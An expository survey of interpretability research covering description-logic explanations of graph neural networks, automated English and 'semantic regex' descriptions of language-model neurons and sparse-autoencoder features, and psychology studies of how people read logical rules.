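Köhler and Heindorf (2024), in *Utilizing Description Logics for Global Explanations of Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks*, searched for expressions in the description logic EL that describe which nodes a network assigns to a class. These expressions describe the output of the whole network, not its individual neurons. The graphs are heterogeneous, meaning that they have several types of node or edge. In EL, each node type becomes a class and each edge type becomes a role.

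They tested the method on one synthetic dataset, a random graph of 10,000 nodes with 1,000 small "houses" attached. Each house has an A node as its roof, two B nodes in the middle and two C nodes at the bottom. The random part contains nodes of all three types and a fourth, D. A two-layer network learned to tell the B nodes in houses from the other B nodes with 97% accuracy.

The search begins with random expressions such as B ⊓ ∃to.A, "a B node linked to an A node". In each of ten rounds, it copies every expression, adds another condition of the form ∃to.X at a random place in the copy, and keeps the best 10,000 of the old and new expressions. Köhler and Heindorf compared two ways of scoring them. The first builds 100 random graphs that satisfy the expression and measures how strongly the network assigns the node in question to the class, with a penalty for length. The second measures fidelity,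 the share of nodes in a validation set for which the expression and the network agree.

They also wrote three expressions by hand to match the house. The shortest is

B ⊓ ∃to.(B ⊓ ∃to.C) ⊓ ∃to.A ⊓ ∃to.C.

In English, this is "a B node that is linked to an A node, to a C node, and to another B node that is itself linked to a C node". The expression agreed with the network on 93% of the test nodes. The table gives the ranges for the three expressions of each kind.

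| Expressions | Fidelity on test nodes | Highest network output |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen for network output | 0.50–0.51 | 11.89–12.52 |
| Chosen for fidelity | 0.97 | 0.40–2.67 |
| Written to match the house | 0.93–0.96 | −1.91–2.35 |

The expressions chosen for output are nearly useless for predicting what the network does. About half of the B nodes are in houses, so an expression that was true of no node would also have a fidelity of about 0.50. The chosen expressions are long and require links to D nodes, although houses contain no D nodes. In the graph with the highest output, removing the links between B and D nodes lowered the output from 12.52 to 5.87, more than removing any other kind of link did. Köhler and Heindorf conclude that the network learned spurious correlations, but the graphs are unlike those in the dataset, so they may show only how the network behaves on unfamiliar inputs.

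The expressions chosen for fidelity are much better, and the evidence for them is fairly strong because the test nodes played no part in the search. They could be easier to read, however. One of them is

B ⊓ ∃to.(C ⊓ ∃to.(B ⊓ ∃to.B) ⊓ ∃to.C) ⊓ ∃to.A ⊓ ∃to.B.

The inner condition ∃to.(B ⊓ ∃to.B) requires the C node to be linked to a B node that has a B neighbour. If links go both ways, as they do in a house, the original B node always meets this condition, so it is redundant. Without it, the expression reads "a B node linked to an A node, to another B node, and to a C node that is linked to another C node". Removing such conditions automatically would shorten the expressions without changing their meaning.

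### What EL leaves out

EL suits the house task, because a house is a fixed arrangement of parts that must be present. Köhler and Heindorf illustrate its limits with an invented case of fraud. An asset account A is fraudulent if it sends money to at least two accounts, each a business account (B) or a personal one (P), that send money on to a criminal account C. With t for "sends money to", ALCQ can express this directly:

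A ⊓ ≥2 t.((B ⊔ P) ⊓ ∃t.C).

The closest EL expression they give is

A ⊓ ∃t.(B ⊓ ∃t.C) ⊓ ∃t.(P ⊓ ∃t.C).

This covers an account that pays one business and one person, but not one that pays two businesses. Repeating ∃t.(B ⊓ ∃t.C) doesn't require two different businesses, because a single business account satisfies both copies. A list of EL expressions could replace the OR, but it couldn't replace the counting or make an exception for accounts that also pay a regulator.

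EL's inability to count also affects the scores based on network output. The expressions with the highest output repeat conditions such as ∃to.B. Repetition doesn't change an expression's meaning in EL, but the program that builds a graph from the expression may create a separate node for each copy, and a network that sums over neighbours responds to the number of nodes. An expression can therefore score higher than a shorter one with the same meaning, and a reader who knows EL could not tell why. Köhler and Heindorf plan to extend their method to ALCQ, which can express counts.

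### Describing single neurons

Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) adapted the method of Mu and Andreas to graphs in *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis*. Their basic concepts include is(X), which is true of nodes labelled X; next-to(X), which is true of nodes with a neighbour labelled X; and conditions on a node's degree (its number of neighbours). They chose a separate set of concepts for each dataset. A beam search of width ten combines the concepts and their negations with AND and OR.

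A formula's score on a graph is its IoU multiplied by the share of the neuron's total activation that falls on the nodes the formula covers. The score is 1 for a perfect match and is lower if the formula misses the nodes where the neuron is most active. The overall score is the average over all graphs, so a small molecule counts as much as a large one.

The concepts in these formulas contain relations, although the formulas look propositional. Next-to(X) is ∃edge.X in description logic, and "degree at least 8" is ≥8 edge.Thing. The formula for neuron 28 in a network that classifies molecules is true of atoms that are neither fluorine nor chlorine and have exactly one carbon neighbour. This requires negation and counting, so EL can't express it. Because the relations are built into the concepts, the search never has to handle variables or nested roles.

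The networks had three layers and classified whole graphs. On MUTAG, a collection of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, Xuanyuan and colleagues found neurons for carbon rings and for NO₂ groups, a known sign of mutagenicity. At least three neurons detected NO₂, and the formulas describing them differed slightly. In Reddit-Binary, the nodes are users, and the network separates question-and-answer threads from discussions. One neuron in that network responded to a few users replying to many others.

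On IMDB-Binary, which separates action films from romances using graphs of people who appeared together, degree alone described many neurons perfectly. Neuron 21 fires on nodes with a degree of at most 7 and supports "action", while neuron 12 fires on nodes with a degree of at most 5 and supports "romance". Only nodes with a degree of 6 or 7 activate neuron 21 but not neuron 12, so the two formulas together describe the evidence for "action" more precisely than either does alone.

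Xuanyuan and colleagues compared their results with XGNN, which generates a graph that the network assigns strongly to a class. XGNN's graphs often didn't resemble the data. Its graphs for mutagenic molecules contained no carbon rings, and its graph for action films was a single node. Köhler and Heindorf also found that maximizing a network's output is a poor way to find typical behaviour. Xuanyuan and colleagues define a concept as interpretable if someone who knows only its description can accurately predict where it is true, but they didn't test this on people.

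### Matching the vocabulary to the network

The scores were higher than in earlier work on images and text, which Xuanyuan and colleagues attribute to the small number of layers. The vocabulary probably helps too, because its concepts describe labels and neighbours, and a GNN computes with labels and sums over neighbours. By contrast, nothing in the architecture of an image classifier suggests that its neurons should match "bullring" or "dining room".

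The lack of nested concepts also offers another explanation for two of their results. Neurons had lower scores in networks trained for longer, sometimes without any gain in accuracy. On MUTAG, networks trained for 100 and 400 epochs (passes through the training data) had the same test accuracy, but neurons matched the concepts much better after 100 epochs. In ten-layer networks, scores also fell from one layer to the next. Xuanyuan and colleagues conclude that longer training makes neurons harder to interpret. But even a barely trained neuron computes something from labels and sums over neighbours, so simple concepts may fit it even if it has learned nothing useful. Later in training, or in deeper layers, a neuron may respond to arrangements several steps away that need nested expressions such as "has a neighbour with at least two blue neighbours". Repeating the search with nested concepts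 would show how much of the decline comes from the vocabulary.

A description can also overstate what a network can compute. The "carbon ring" neuron, for example, can't detect rings. A carbon atom in a plain ring has two carbon neighbours, each with two carbon neighbours of its own, and so does an atom in the middle of a long carbon chain. A three-layer network therefore gives both atoms the same values. The label presumably works on MUTAG because atoms with such surroundings are usually in rings there, and it is easier to read than an exact account of the surroundings. However, it would lead a reader to expect no response to a long carbon chain, while the theory shows that a neuron that fires on an atom in a plain ring also fires on one in the middle of a long chain.

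## A pattern language for language-model features

In a graph, a program can look up every label and link that a description mentions. A program can also read some structure in a text, such as spelling and word order, but many neurons in language models respond to meaning or topic, which nobody has annotated. Researchers therefore usually rely on English descriptions written by another language model.

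Recent work mostly describes features instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations x as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), x ≈ W_dec f + b_dec.

ReLU replaces negative values with 0, and training pushes most values in f to 0 as well. Each position in f is a feature, and its value is the feature's activation. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *DECODE* that SAEs typically have between 16,384 and 262,144 features, too many to inspect by hand.

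### How often English descriptions are wrong

In 2023, Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. They then had GPT-4 predict each neuron's activations from the description alone, and scored the description by the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Only 0.6% of the neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of these high-scoring descriptions.

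Huang and colleagues treated each description as a set of strings. "Years between 2000 and 2003", for example, covers "2001" but not "pizza". They had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases from each set and write a sentence around each one, then checked whether the neuron activated on them. They also collected strings that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether the description covered them.

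The descriptions had an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50. On average, the neurons were inactive on more than a third of what their descriptions covered, and the descriptions missed half of what activated the neurons. The test was strict because it counted any activation above zero, while GPT-4 had written the descriptions from the strongest activations.

A description can be wrong and still get a high score from GPT-4, because the score used only ten texts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake affects the score only if one of the random texts contains "2001". If 0.1% of texts do, the chance of that is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

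In some of the errors, the description names the most obvious category in the top examples but misses the exact condition for activation. One neuron had the description "small or minor changes, issues or improvements" but activated about equally on words for big changes. Another had the description "days of the week", but days often failed to activate it unless they followed "on", and "Google" and "Facebook" also activated it after "on".

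Huang and colleagues also tested whether the network uses the neurons as described. The model completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If certain neurons represent the year, replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". Across tasks like this, neurons chosen using GPT-4's descriptions mostly had no more effect than random neurons. Neurons whose activations correlated with the relevant words had much more effect, so the layers did contain better candidates.

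### Vague wording

An English description can be accurate but ambiguous. One example from Huang and colleagues is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which may or may not include question marks. More than 30% of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to". Similar wording in "mentions of pizza and related food items" could refer to Italian dishes, pizza toppings or both.

Later methods still have this problem. A prompt in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) forbids phrases such as "various textual patterns". According to one description in *NeuronScope* (2026), a neuron activates on "is", "be" and "it" in statements, explanations, descriptions or instructions, which rules out very little text.

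Huang and colleagues considered restricting English to a fragment with fixed meanings, but were concerned that readers would then need specialized training. If training is necessary anyway, they argued, it may be better to use an existing formalism with a rigorous interpretation, such as a programming language.

### The components of a semantic regex

The semantic regexes of Boggust and colleagues are a compromise between a programming language and English. They are named after regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text. The table shows five of the components of semantic regexes.

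| Component | Example | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol: an exact string | [:symbol color:] | "color" in "a splash of color" |
| Lexeme: any form of a word | [:lexeme color:] | "colors", "coloring" |
| Field: a category of meaning | [:field color:] | "blue" in "blue jeans" |
| Context: a pattern within a certain topic | @{:context politics:}([:field color:]) | "blue" in "a blue state", but not in "blue skies" |
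| Sequence: one pattern directly after another | [:lexeme color:][:field color:] | "color blue" |

Alternation, written as a vertical bar, matches either of two patterns. The pattern

[:field color:]([:symbol and:]|[:symbol or:])[:field color:]

matches "green or yellow" and "black and white". A question mark makes the preceding part optional, so [:symbol a:][:field color:]?[:field flower:] matches both "a red rose" and "a daisy".

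Boggust and colleagues chose these components by examining thousands of features on Neuronpedia, a website that shows which texts activate the features of various models. They added a component for each kind of pattern that kept recurring, as long as the language stayed intelligible. They stopped when the language could describe every feature they had examined.

Their conference slides compare an English description with a semantic regex for a feature that activates on "covered", "covering" and similar words in texts about journalists. The English description mentions verbs for "covering or reporting events or issues, often in a critical context". A reader might expect the feature to activate on "reported" and wouldn't know whether the context has to be critical. The semantic regex, `@{:context journalism:}([:lexeme cover:])`, matches only forms of "cover" in a journalism context, whether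 or not that context is critical.

### Why it is not a regular language

A regular language is a set of strings that a program can recognize by reading one character at a time with a fixed amount of memory. Patterns built only from symbols, lexemes, sequence, alternation and the optional marker would describe regular languages. Fields and contexts go beyond this, because no rule about characters determines whether a passage is about politics.

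As a result, a program can't check a semantic regex the way it checks "water OR river" against a mask. A person or another language model has to judge whether the text fits. Searching thousands of candidates would require many such judgements, so instead of searching, Boggust and colleagues showed GPT-4o-mini a feature's ten most activating examples, with the activating words marked, and asked it to write one pattern with as few components as possible.

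### Accuracy compared with English

Boggust and colleagues described 100 features per layer from each of three SAE collections, one for GPT-2 Small and two for Gemma-2-2B with about 16,000 and 65,000 features per layer. They compared the patterns with two existing methods that prompt GPT-4o-mini for English descriptions. The older, from Bills and colleagues, lists the activation of every token in five examples. The newer, from Paulo and colleagues, marks the activating words in 20 examples.

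GPT-4o-mini also served as the judge, on six measures:

- **Clarity:** it writes new texts from the description, and the score is higher if these activate the feature more than random texts do.
- **Detection:** it decides which of 100 texts fit the description, when half of them activate the feature.
- **Fuzzing:** it makes the same decision about marked words within the texts.
- **Responsiveness and purity:** it rates how clearly each text fits, and two different formulas compare the ratings with the activations.
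- **Faithfulness:** it checks whether the model's own output fits the description more often when the feature is amplified than when it is switched off.

A new method is non-inferior if a statistical test rules out its being worse by more than a chosen margin, here 5%. The table gives average scores, first for the newer English method, then for semantic regexes.

| Measure | GPT-2 | Gemma, 16k | Gemma, 65k | Non-inferiority shown for |
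|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.70, 0.68 | 0.59, 0.57 | 0.45, 0.47 | all three |
| Detection | 0.86, 0.81 | 0.86, 0.79 | 0.85, 0.79 | GPT-2 |
| Fuzzing | 0.88, 0.83 | 0.86, 0.77 | 0.85, 0.79 | none |
| Responsiveness | 0.87, 0.83 | 0.82, 0.76 | 0.79, 0.76 | Gemma, 65k |
| Purity | 0.78, 0.66 | 0.77, 0.58 | 0.75, 0.59 | none |
| Faithfulness | 0.52, 0.37 | 0.49, 0.38 | 0.40, 0.28 | none |

Boggust and colleagues conclude that semantic regexes are as accurate as English descriptions. The table supports this on the clarity measure, but 13 of the 18 comparisons did not show that semantic regexes were non-inferior, and with this many features the gaps in purity are too large to be due to chance. Even the detection result on GPT-2 is borderline. Across the 1,838 GPT-2 descriptions of each kind on the project's results page, the gap is 6 points (87.7% against 81.3%).

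The scores suggest that some semantic regexes are too narrow. Clarity is similar to precision, which favours narrow descriptions. Detection, fuzzing, responsiveness and purity use texts that activate the feature, and a narrow description misses some of them.

The methods being compared differ in more than their language, however. The newer English method used twice as many examples as the semantic regexes and marked only words above 60% of the feature's maximum activation, compared with 30% for the regexes. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, also had to learn the pattern language from a short explanation in the prompt. Boggust and colleagues observed that it sometimes misread a component, so some low scores may be due to the judge's errors. Two of the sample patterns in the prompt for clarity use notation that the language doesn't have.

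Semantic regexes had better clarity than the older English method in all three collections, and better detection, fuzzing and responsiveness on GPT-2 and the larger Gemma collection. Boggust and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on 520 GPT-2 features, with the more capable GPT-4o as both writer and judge. They report that the choice of model made no difference to the ranking, but their averages show that the older method caught up. Its responsiveness rose from 0.83 to 0.90, while that of semantic regexes stayed at 0.84, and it moved slightly ahead in detection and fuzzing. Semantic regexes kept their lead only in clarity. Better models may therefore reduce the benefit of the structured language, at least by these measures.

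### The model as judge

Researchers often use the same model to write and judge descriptions. Boggust and colleagues defend this by arguing that checking a description is easier than writing one. Kim and colleagues call it a "self-referential loop", because the judge may share the writer's mistakes and nobody knows the correct description of a feature. They propose putting people back into the process and using agreement between three describing models as a sign of which descriptions to trust, though they concede that models can agree because they share biases.

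In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured how stable such scores are. They scored English descriptions of features in two other language models and varied one part of the procedure at a time. Their main statistic is the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. It is close to 1 if every feature keeps its score and close to 0 if the scores are mostly noise.

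With a different random sample of activating texts, this share was at most 0.18 for detection and about zero for purity. For fuzzing, it never exceeded 0.35 under any change, even when only the description was reworded. Scores averaged over many features varied much less. In one model, average detection ranged from 0.655 to 0.688 across four collections of text.

If the same holds for semantic regexes, the averages in the table above are more trustworthy than the score of any single description. But the averages could still be biased if GPT-4o-mini interprets English more accurately than it interprets semantic regexes, and scoring more features wouldn't correct that bias.

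### Shorter and more consistent descriptions

Semantic regexes have a median length of 41 characters, compared with 139 for the newer English method and 55 for the older one. The 41 characters include notation, so the content is even shorter. In [:symbol 54:], for example, only two of the 13 characters are content. In the English description of the same feature, "54" indicates a year, time or numeric reference often associated with events.

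Boggust and colleagues also tested whether a method produces the same description from different examples of the same feature. They took five features per layer from the GPT-2 collection and generated five descriptions of each from different random samples of activating texts. The descriptions were identical 33.6% of the time for semantic regexes, 12.2% for the older English method and 0% for the newer one.

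Semantic regexes can help find redundant features. For example, two Gemma features in different layers both activate on "Advertisement". Their English descriptions were different, "the word Advertisement" and "advertisement markers", but both had the semantic regex [:symbol Advertisement:], so a program can match them by comparing strings.

But comparing strings puts English at a disadvantage, because two long sentences are almost never identical even if they mean the same thing. The 0% therefore doesn't show that the newer English method's descriptions of a feature differ in meaning from one run to the next. A fairer comparison would measure how often two descriptions cover the same texts. Consistent descriptions can also be wrong, as when every sample of texts suggests the same overly simple pattern.

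### Complexity across layers

Because the components of a semantic regex can be counted, Boggust and colleagues could compare whole layers. They generated patterns for 1,000 features per layer in each collection and found that with depth, the average number of components rises, as does the share of fields, while the share of lexemes falls. Early layers have more features with a single component, such as [:lexeme run:]. Later layers have more sequences and alternations, such as [:symbol born:][:field location:][:field date:].

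They interpret this as the features themselves becoming more complex, which agrees with earlier research that used other methods. This is plausible, but a long pattern can also mean that a feature has several unrelated triggers or that the language lacks a suitable component, and counting components doesn't distinguish these cases. It would help to know whether the longer patterns in later layers fit as well as the short ones in early layers.

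### A test on 24 experts

Boggust and colleagues also tested the descriptions on people. They recruited 24 AI experts from their own organization and chose 12 GPT-2 features. Each participant saw three semantic regexes and three English descriptions, each for a different feature. For each description, participants wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that should not. The score was the highest activation among the three phrases minus the activation on the near miss, so participants scored higher if they understood the feature's limits.

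On 9 of the 12 features, participants did as well or better with the semantic regex than with the English description. One feature activates on forms of "expect" followed by "to". Its English description also included the claim that the phrase indicates "anticipation or prediction regarding future events or outcomes". One participant took this as a condition and wrote a sentence that merely mentions the phrase "expected to" as a near miss, but the feature activated strongly on it. The semantic regex [:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:] has no added claim that could be misread as a condition.

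Another feature activates on times followed by "p.m.". Every participant who saw the pattern [:field time:][:symbol p.m.:] included "p.m." in their phrases. One participant who read the English description took it to mean any evening time and left out "p.m.".

English descriptions did much better on two features. One activates on days of the week within full sentences, and its semantic regex was [:field days of the week:]. Many participants who saw the regex wrote just "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. The English description mentioned days "indicating specific events", which led people to write longer phrases with higher activations. Participants had read the semantic regex correctly, but it left out a condition. The English description of Huang and colleagues' neuron for days after "on" also left out a condition. The semantic regex [:symbol on:][:field days of the week:]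 would have stated that one, but the language has no component that means "within a full sentence".

The evidence is thin, with only 12 features and about six readers for each description. If neither format were better and there were no ties, semantic regexes would win on at least 9 of 12 features about 7% of the time by chance. The study also counted ties in their favour, which makes such a result more likely. Boggust and colleagues present the study as a source of qualitative insight, and its examples are more informative than the count of wins.

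The choice of features also limits the result to how people read accurate descriptions. Both descriptions of a feature had to score above 75% in detection, and the researchers then hand-picked 12 features whose descriptions they had verified. In practice, a reader doesn't know which descriptions are accurate, and semantic regexes scored lower than the newer English method on most automatic measures.

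Participants learned the notation from a short explanation and one example, and they asked more questions about the English descriptions than about the patterns. Boggust and colleagues take this as evidence that structured languages don't require specialized training. It is good evidence about AI experts, many of whom have probably used regular expressions. The survey also repeated the explanation of the notation beside the questions. An ordinary reader who came across a semantic regex in a report would have neither that experience nor the explanation.

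### English inside the brackets

The language specifies how components combine, but the words inside fields and contexts are still English. The pattern [:field musician:] describes a feature that activates on famous musicians such as Taylor Swift. Boggust and colleagues point out that a reader would wrongly expect "guitarist" to activate it too. They suggest extending the language with subcategories such as musician.name.

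The examples in the prompts also use "field" for several relations. [:field color:] matches members of a category, such as "blue". [:field run:] matches words with similar meanings, such as "jog" and "sprint". [:field human rights legislation:] matches phrases on a topic, such as "called on Dutch", and [:field Capitalized Word:] describes spelling. A reader who sees only the word "field" has to guess which relation applies, as with "related to" in English.

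Since fields and contexts accept any phrase, the language can express almost anything English can. Someone could write [:field words that suggest a person is about to apologize:], but the formal notation would add nothing. The language is most precise when a pattern consists mostly of symbols and lexemes. Huang and colleagues likewise found that English descriptions of a string's form, such as its spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for other descriptions.

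A feature can also have several correct patterns. The pattern @{:context Germany:}([:symbol German:]) adds a context that the word "German" already implies. The language doesn't specify whether [:symbol fruit:] matches "Fruit", so GPT-4o-mini sometimes listed both spellings and sometimes only one. Boggust and colleagues suggest a style guide like those for programming languages, and a marker for ignoring capitalization. Both would make it easier to find redundant features by comparing strings.

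Features with unrelated triggers remain a problem. If a feature has only two, an alternation such as [:field clothing:]|[:field Ernest:] is readable. For more complicated features, GPT-4o-mini produced long alternations of items such as "by", an opening bracket, "last" and "then", under the context "syntax". Boggust and colleagues call these alternations incoherent, and they resemble the long OR formulas for image neurons.

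### What activating examples cannot show

The patterns also miss whatever keeps a feature inactive, because GPT-4o-mini receives only texts that activate the feature. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) took their rules from the network's weights instead. They studied the attention layers of GPT-2 Small, which let each token in a text draw on the tokens before it.

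The basic rule used by Friedman and colleagues has the form "A, then later B". For example, one feature in the first layer activates on "then" if "If" occurred earlier. To find these rules, they calculated from the weights how strongly B draws on A and how much A promotes the feature, then ranked up to 10,000 pairs per feature. They report that around 100 such rules describe most features well. Features in higher layers needed more rules, and the rules fit them less well, which is consistent with the rise in complexity that Boggust and colleagues found.

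Some features also have absence rules, where an earlier word suppresses their activation. One feature activates at the end of web addresses, after "://" and then "com", but less strongly if "twitter" occurs in the text. When Friedman and colleagues added copies of suppressing words to the beginning of texts, the average activation of first-layer features fell further with each copy. Their figures for the share of features with suppression range from over a fourth to a majority, depending on the passage. They also found a few features whose activation depends on how many times a word occurs, such as one that tends to activate more strongly when "games" occurs several times.

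Semantic regexes can't express any of this, because the parts of a sequence must be next to each other and the language has neither NOT nor counting. A writer could put "no mention of Twitter" into a context, but would first have to know about the exception, and the most activating examples are unlikely to reveal it. The rules from the weights can reveal it, but hardly anyone would read a list of 100 rules as a description. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) also starts from inside the network, using a feature's column of W_dec, but turns it into a verbal explanation.

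## How well people read logical descriptions

Most studies of neuron descriptions did not test them on readers. In the semantic regex study, 24 AI experts used descriptions to predict activations, and in the studies of induced concept lists by Widmer and by Dalal and colleagues, people judged the lists. Most of the evidence on how people read formulas therefore comes from psychologists who study categories and computer scientists who study rules and ontologies.

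### Concepts of equal size and unequal difficulty

In 1961, Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins compared six kinds of concept using eight objects. The objects differ in three features with two values each, such as large or small, dark or light, and round or square. Each concept splits the objects into four that belong to it and four that don't. The researchers measured how many examples people needed to see before they could classify the objects correctly.

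One of the six kinds is a single attribute, such as "large", and another is an exclusive-or, such as "large or dark, but not both". Each covers four of the eight objects, but the exclusive-or needs a longer formula, "(large AND NOT dark) OR (dark AND NOT large)". Size alone gives no information about whether an object fits the exclusive-or, because half of the large objects and half of the small ones do. People learned the single attribute fastest and the exclusive-or second fastest. Three other kinds were about equally difficult, and people were slowest to learn a rule that depends on whether an object has an odd number of the three features.

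Feldman (2000) noticed in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* that this order matches the length of the shortest equivalent formula with AND, OR and NOT. He gives the lengths as 1 for the single attribute, 4 for the exclusive-or, 6 for each of the three middle kinds and 10 for the last. He then tested all 41 kinds of concept that have three or four features and between two and four objects in the smaller class. The 215 participants studied drawings of "amoebas" that differed in their nuclei. They saw every example and non-example of a species for 10 to 20 seconds and then classified the drawings one by one.

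Accuracy fell as the shortest formula for a concept grew longer. People also did better when a concept had fewer examples than non-examples. Together, these two factors explained about half of the variation in accuracy between concepts.

Two of the lengths Feldman gives for the original six kinds are too high, because he shortened the formulas with approximate methods. One of the middle kinds can be written as "(large AND round) OR (dark AND NOT round)", which has four concepts, no more than the exclusive-or. Another is "at least two of large, dark and round", which needs only five. Length therefore can't explain why the exclusive-or was easier than all three middle kinds.

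Pape, Kurtz and Sayama (2014), in *Complexity Measures and Concept Learning*, report that later experiments found that advantage only when the instructions encouraged people to look for rules or attend to particular features. The exclusive-or was harder than the middle kinds for children, for rhesus monkeys, and for adults who classified colours by brightness, hue and saturation.

Pape and colleagues propose a measure based on how uncertain someone remains about whether an object fits a concept when they know only some of its features. With four examples and four non-examples, the uncertainty starts at one bit. The measure adds up the uncertainty that remains after learning one feature and after learning two. One version assumes that people attend to the most informative features, and the other averages over all features. The table applies their definition to the concepts above.

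| Concept | Shortest formula | Uncertainty, best features | Uncertainty, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| large | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| large or dark, but not both | 4 | 2.00 | 2.67 |
| (large AND round) OR (dark AND NOT round) | 4 | 2.31 | 2.37 |
| at least two of large, dark and round | 5 | 2.31 | 2.31 |

The first version ranks the exclusive-or as easier than the two concepts below it, as in the original experiment. The second ranks it as harder, as it was for the children and monkeys. A short formula gives little help to a person who can't easily pick out the two relevant features.

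All these participants had to work out the rule from examples, but the reader of a neuron description has the formula and only has to apply it. *Information Acquisition Under Resource Limitations in a Noisy Environment* (2020) suggests that a concept may be harder to learn than to work with, or the reverse. The exclusive-or should still be awkward for readers, because they have to check both concepts every time.

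### What slows readers down

In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) gave people rules to apply. They recruited 600 participants online, 100 for each of six experiments, and analysed the answers of the 452 who got enough practice questions right. Each question described an alien's situation, listed rules for what the alien likes to eat, and recommended some ingredients. Participants had to decide whether the recommendation followed from the rules. Half of the experiments used medicines instead of food.

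The rules had the form "weekend and raining → sad" and "sad → vegetables and candy or spices". The first rule defines "sad", a new concept that the reader needs for the second rule. The table shows how many seconds each change added to the time for a correct answer.

| Change | Food | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| One more item in the conclusions | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 | 4.6 |
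| One more repetition of a condition | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Writing concepts out in full instead of defining them on separate lines | −15.3 | −11.8 |

New concepts and extra lines slowed readers the most. After correction for the number of tests, the effect of longer conclusions was not statistically significant, and neither was the effect of repetition in the medicine experiment. Accuracy changed little, probably because participants were told to put accuracy before speed and the analysis excluded those who had failed the practice questions.

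Narayanan and colleagues expected definitions to save time by shortening the rules, but participants were much faster when the rules spelled everything out. This counts against operators such as Mu and Andreas's NEIGHBORS(couch), which stands for five words that the reader has to look up. However, every question concerned a different alien, so participants had little opportunity to reuse a definition they had learned. A definition that recurs in hundreds of neuron descriptions might be worth learning. A familiar word such as "seat" needs no definition, and Schmid and colleagues found in 2016 that intermediate concepts sometimes save time when people can recognize what they mean.

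The time it takes to read extra lines matters for methods that give a neuron several formulas. La Rosa and colleagues describe each neuron with five formulas, one for each range of activation. If each extra line takes a reader three or four seconds, the other four formulas add about 15 seconds, not including the time spent comparing them.

### Preferring a rule without understanding it

Readers may also like a description that they can't apply correctly. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) distinguishes comprehensibility from plausibility. One rule is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it.

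They tested plausibility with pairs of rules that a computer had learned from data. In each pair, one rule was longer, but both were about equally general and accurate. For example, one rule classified a mushroom as edible if it smelled of anise, and the other if it had broad gills, a smooth stalk, a single ring and brown spores. Online participants chose the more plausible rule and indicated how strongly they preferred it. The table gives the correlation between a rule's length and this preference, measured by Kendall's τ, which is 0 if length makes no difference and positive if people prefer longer rules.

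| Subject of the rules | Judgments | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents in a country | 408 | 0.05 |
| Quality of life in a city | 184 | 0.20 |
| Film ratings | 160 | −0.01 |
| Poisonous and edible mushrooms | 250 | 0.37 |

People preferred longer rules for cities and mushrooms, and length made no clear difference for the other two topics. One reason may be that a longer rule describes a thing more fully. Fürnkranz and colleagues point out that "has a trunk" is enough to identify an elephant among animals, but a reader learns little from it about what elephants are like.

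Another possible reason is that some participants misread "and". In everyday English, "he invited friends and colleagues" doesn't mean that every guest was both. Someone who reads a rule this way will think that each added condition makes it cover more cases, when it actually covers fewer. Fürnkranz and colleagues therefore repeated the city and mushroom experiments with an entry test that included rules whose conditions could not all be true at once. The share of people who failed rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities (−0.03) and fell to 0.28 for mushrooms.

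The harder test also changed who took part, so a better understanding of "and" may not fully explain the drop. But the failure rates alone suggest that many people misread a plain list of conditions joined by "and".

Earlier studies of rules and decision trees also gave different answers depending on what they measured. Fürnkranz and colleagues report that Huysmans and colleagues (2011) found people answered questions more slowly and less accurately with larger models. Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) asked 100 students which models they found more understandable, and the students chose the larger ones for a familiar subject but the smaller ones for an unfamiliar subject.

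The studies in which people ranked explanations of a bird classifier, or chose between lists of concepts for sets of pictures, measured which explanations people preferred. People may prefer an explanation because it is more convincing, but they may still predict the network's behaviour badly. The semantic regex study came closer to testing comprehension, because people wrote phrases and the researchers measured the resulting activations.

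Showing readers a score can also mislead them. In a third experiment, Fürnkranz and colleagues showed participants the accuracy of each film rule and the number of films it covered. Participants preferred rules with higher accuracy (a correlation of 0.24), but the number of films had no clear effect (−0.08). Readers might be just as uncritical of a neuron formula whose high score comes from very few images.

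### Errors with "not", "some" and "only"

Description logic has more operators that people can misread. In *The usability of description logics*, Warren, Mulholland and colleagues (2014) tested 12 computing researchers, all of whom knew at least a little logic. Each answered 21 questions about whether a conclusion followed from some statements. The statements used English words in place of symbols, such as "some" for ∃ and "only" for ∀.

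At least 10 of the 12 participants got 16 of the questions right. The worst results came from a negated conjunction. Participants read that everything is exactly one of an event, a quality, an object or something abstract. They also read that A is "not (Event and Quality)", and had to decide whether A must be an object or something abstract. It need not be, because nothing is both an event and a quality and the statement therefore rules out nothing. Only three participants answered correctly, compared with 11 when the statement was "not (Event or Quality)".

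With 12 people and two possible answers, guessing would produce a result this poor about 7% of the time. But Warren and colleagues cite a similar result from Khemlani and colleagues (2012), whose participants had no training in logic and were right 18% of the time about "not (A and B)" and 89% of the time about "not (A or B)".

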